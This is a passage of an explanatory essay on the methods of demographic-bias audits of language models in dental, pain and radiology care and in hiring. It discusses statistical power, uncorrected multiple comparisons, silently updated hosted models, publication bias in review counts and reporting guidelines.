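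The dental audit reports significant differences and the pain audit reports almost none, in large part because the dental audit was more precise. With 705 X-rays, it detected shifts as small as 0.01 points. The pain audit had 50 main cases, and its confidence intervals for pain ratings typically extended almost a tenth of a point on either side of the estimate, so it would have missed most shifts as small as those in the dental audit. Both results are consistent with models that respond slightly to demographic labels in these tasks.

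For the same X-rays, Claude gave women a slightly better outlook than men, Gemini gave them a slightly worse one, and GPT-5.4 showed no difference. An audit of only one of these models would have reached a conclusion about sex that did not hold for the other two.

The models also disagreed about what was wrong with the teeth. When given no demographic information, Gemini named an impacted tooth as the main problem in 85 percent of the X-rays and Claude did so in 3 percent. Experts had marked an impacted tooth in 36 percent. If the experts were right, Gemini named a problem that wasn't there in at least 49 percent of the X-rays. Saravi and colleagues did not score accuracy, and they describe their findings as sensitivity to demographic cues rather than clinical bias. A small gap in a pipeline that misreads X-rays is weak evidence about the gap in one that reads them well.

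The written case may also have limited the effects. Every X-ray came with the same description of a 42-year-old with three weeks of intermittent discomfort, and Claude recommended endodontic treatment, such as a root canal, for 97 percent of the X-rays. That left little room for race or sex to change the recommendation.

### Ten significant gaps, then four, then none

Horiuchi and colleagues tested whether the prompt affects a model's bias by giving it diagnostic puzzles from the journal *Radiology* with three different prompts. The first asked for the most likely diagnosis, the second told the model to repeat the process ten times and reconcile the results, and the third told it to think step by step. Three radiologists judged whether each diagnosis was correct. The researchers found ten significant differences by race or sex with the first prompt, four with the second and none with the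 third. They suggest that asking for step-by-step reasoning may reduce bias.

The counts of significant results are weak evidence for this. The study made 288 comparisons without correcting for multiple tests and found 14 significant results, about as many as we would expect if no groups differed. Each prompt had 96 comparisons, so we would expect about five significant results per prompt by chance. One prompt had ten and another had none, but many of the comparisons used the same answers, which makes the counts vary more than they would if the tests were independent. The smallest reported P values are about 0.02, so none of the 14 results would remain significant after the Benjamini-Hochberg correction.

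A gap between groups can be significant with one prompt and not with another even if the prompt did not change it. In the study's largest effect, Gemini's odds of giving a correct diagnosis from the images were 1.19 times as high for Hispanic women as for White women with the basic prompt (confidence interval 1.03 to 1.39) and 1.04 times as high with step-by-step reasoning (0.90 to 1.19). If the two estimates are treated as independent, they differ by only about 1.3 standard errors. Testing directly whether the prompt changed the gaps would be more informative than counting significant results.

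Prompting may still affect bias in radiology. The audit found no clear effect, but it measured only accuracy. A model could diagnose two groups equally well and still recommend different treatment for them.

### Why hiring audits disagree

Audits outside medicine differ even on which groups models favour. In *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), the published version of their teacher-hiring audit, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues found that models slightly favoured women and non-White candidates. Salinas, Haim and Nyarko found in *What's in a Name?* (2024) that models' advice disadvantaged names associated with women and racial minorities. According to Young and Matthews, that study covered 42 prompt templates, and Black women received the worst outcomes.

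Gaebler and colleagues had models rate real job applications, while Salinas and colleagues asked models for advice involving a named person, for example in negotiating the price of a car. Good negotiation advice depends partly on how other people will behave, so the same model might suggest a worse price for a Black buyer because it predicts that sellers will discriminate, and still rate a Black teacher's application highly.

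Two studies from 2024 are harder to reconcile with the teacher-hiring audit because they also dealt with hiring. Nghiem and colleagues tested hiring and salary recommendations with more than 750,000 prompts and found that models favoured White women's names. An and colleagues had models write hiring emails, which favoured White applicants over Hispanic ones, though the pattern depended on the prompt. Both studies used different models and materials from the audit. Running each study's prompts through the others' models would show whether the direction of the gap depends on the prompts or the models.

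Gaebler and colleagues suspect that later tuning meant to correct bias produced their result. If so, the direction of the bias could change whenever a developer revises that tuning, and an older audit may have been accurate for the models it tested.

### Models that change or disappear

Q-Pain gives some idea of how quickly results can become outdated. Its creators tested GPT-2 and GPT-3 and found significant differences in treatment between groups defined by race and gender. Five years after the cases were published, Young and Matthews found almost no significant differences in newer models. They think the most likely reason is that newer models are trained to follow instructions and behave acceptably. The two studies also used different prompts, which may explain part of the change.

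A provider can also change a hosted model without announcing it. Saravi and colleagues logged the model identifier for every request in March 2026. GPT-5.4's identifier contained a date, but "gemini-2.5-flash" and "claude-sonnet-4-6" did not. The pain audit tested Gemini 2.5 Flash eight months later and found no significant differences. Readers can't tell from the name alone whether both teams tested the same version.

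A researcher can repeat part of the audit later to check whether the model's output has changed, but a small sample can miss substantial changes. If a model recommends a second X-ray in half its letters, 100 letters on each date would reliably reveal only a change of about 20 percentage points or more. The gap between groups can also change while the overall average stays the same.

When a provider retires a model, nobody can repeat the audit. Researchers can still reanalyse the saved letters, ask new physicians to score them or correct the statistics, but they can't try another vignette or find out whether different wording would have removed the gap. Downloadable models avoid this problem because researchers can keep a copy, though the two copies of Gemma 3 show that the software and hardware also need to stay the same.

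### What a count of positive studies can show

Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) looked beyond single audits in *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, reviewing 24 studies published up to July 2024. They report that 22 found bias, including 15 of 16 that examined gender and 10 of 11 that examined race or ethnicity. Saravi and colleagues cite the race and ethnicity figure as evidence that demographic bias is pervasive.

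The review's table doesn't support all these counts. It describes four of the 24 studies as finding no significant bias or only minimal bias, which leaves 20. Of the 11 studies of race or ethnicity, two found no significant racial bias, and a third found differences by age but no significant racial bias in diagnosis, which leaves at most eight.

Even correct counts of positive and negative studies would be weak evidence of how common or serious bias is. A study with many outcomes has many chances to find a difference. In the pain audit, six results were significant within configurations but none remained significant after correction across the study, so it could count as positive or negative. A count also treats a study in which the model favoured Black patients the same as one in which it disadvantaged them.

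Publication bias can inflate the share of positive studies, as Omar and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose researchers complete 100 audits and half find a difference. If journals publish 90 percent of those and 30 percent of the rest, 45 of the 60 published audits will have found a difference. A reviewer would see a rate of 75 percent when the rate across all 100 audits is 50 percent.

The studies in the review also measured very different things, including gendered adjectives in Spanish, pictures of surgeons and the reading level of simplified radiology reports. Seven of them tested variants of BERT, an older type of model. Their results can support the claim that researchers have found demographic differences in many tasks, but a hospital can't use them to estimate how likely its own discharge letters are to show such a difference.

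A more useful review would record the size, direction and standard error of each gap in studies with similar tasks and outcomes. It could then estimate how much the gap varies between pipelines, which is the spread of u(G) in the equation above. Its prediction interval would show where the gap for a new pipeline would probably fall. If that interval ran from −0.3 to 0.4 points, the hospital would know that the average was a poor guide and that it needed its own audit.

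### What researchers should report

A reader needs the details of a pipeline to judge what a result applies to. Under TRIPOD-LLM, a 2025 reporting guideline for medical studies of language models, researchers should report the model's name, version and last date of training. They should also report how they prompted the model and which settings they used, such as the temperature and seed.

The medical audits differed in the guidelines they followed and the detail they reported. Horiuchi and colleagues used STARD-AI, a guideline for studies of diagnostic accuracy. They give the exact prompts, temperature, number of repetitions and model identifiers, but they do not give the dates of their requests in the methods section. The missing dates matter most for Gemini, because its identifier has no date. Levartovsky and colleagues followed SQUIRE, a guideline for work on improving health care. They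 do not name the ten models in the main text of their short article.

A model's name and temperature are not enough to identify what an audit tested. In the pain audit, Young and Matthews reached many of the models through a service that can pass requests to different companies, which may run the same model at different levels of compression. They therefore fixed one company for each model and blocked the service from switching. They also saved every full request and response with a timestamp, and published the cases, code and answers. The commercial requests they analysed cost less than $15, so expense is rarely a good reason to test only one configuration when the answers don't need expert scores.

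Scoring is the expensive part of a study of letters or care plans, so a hospital could divide the scored outputs among several prompt wordings and vignettes and report the gap between demographic groups for each.
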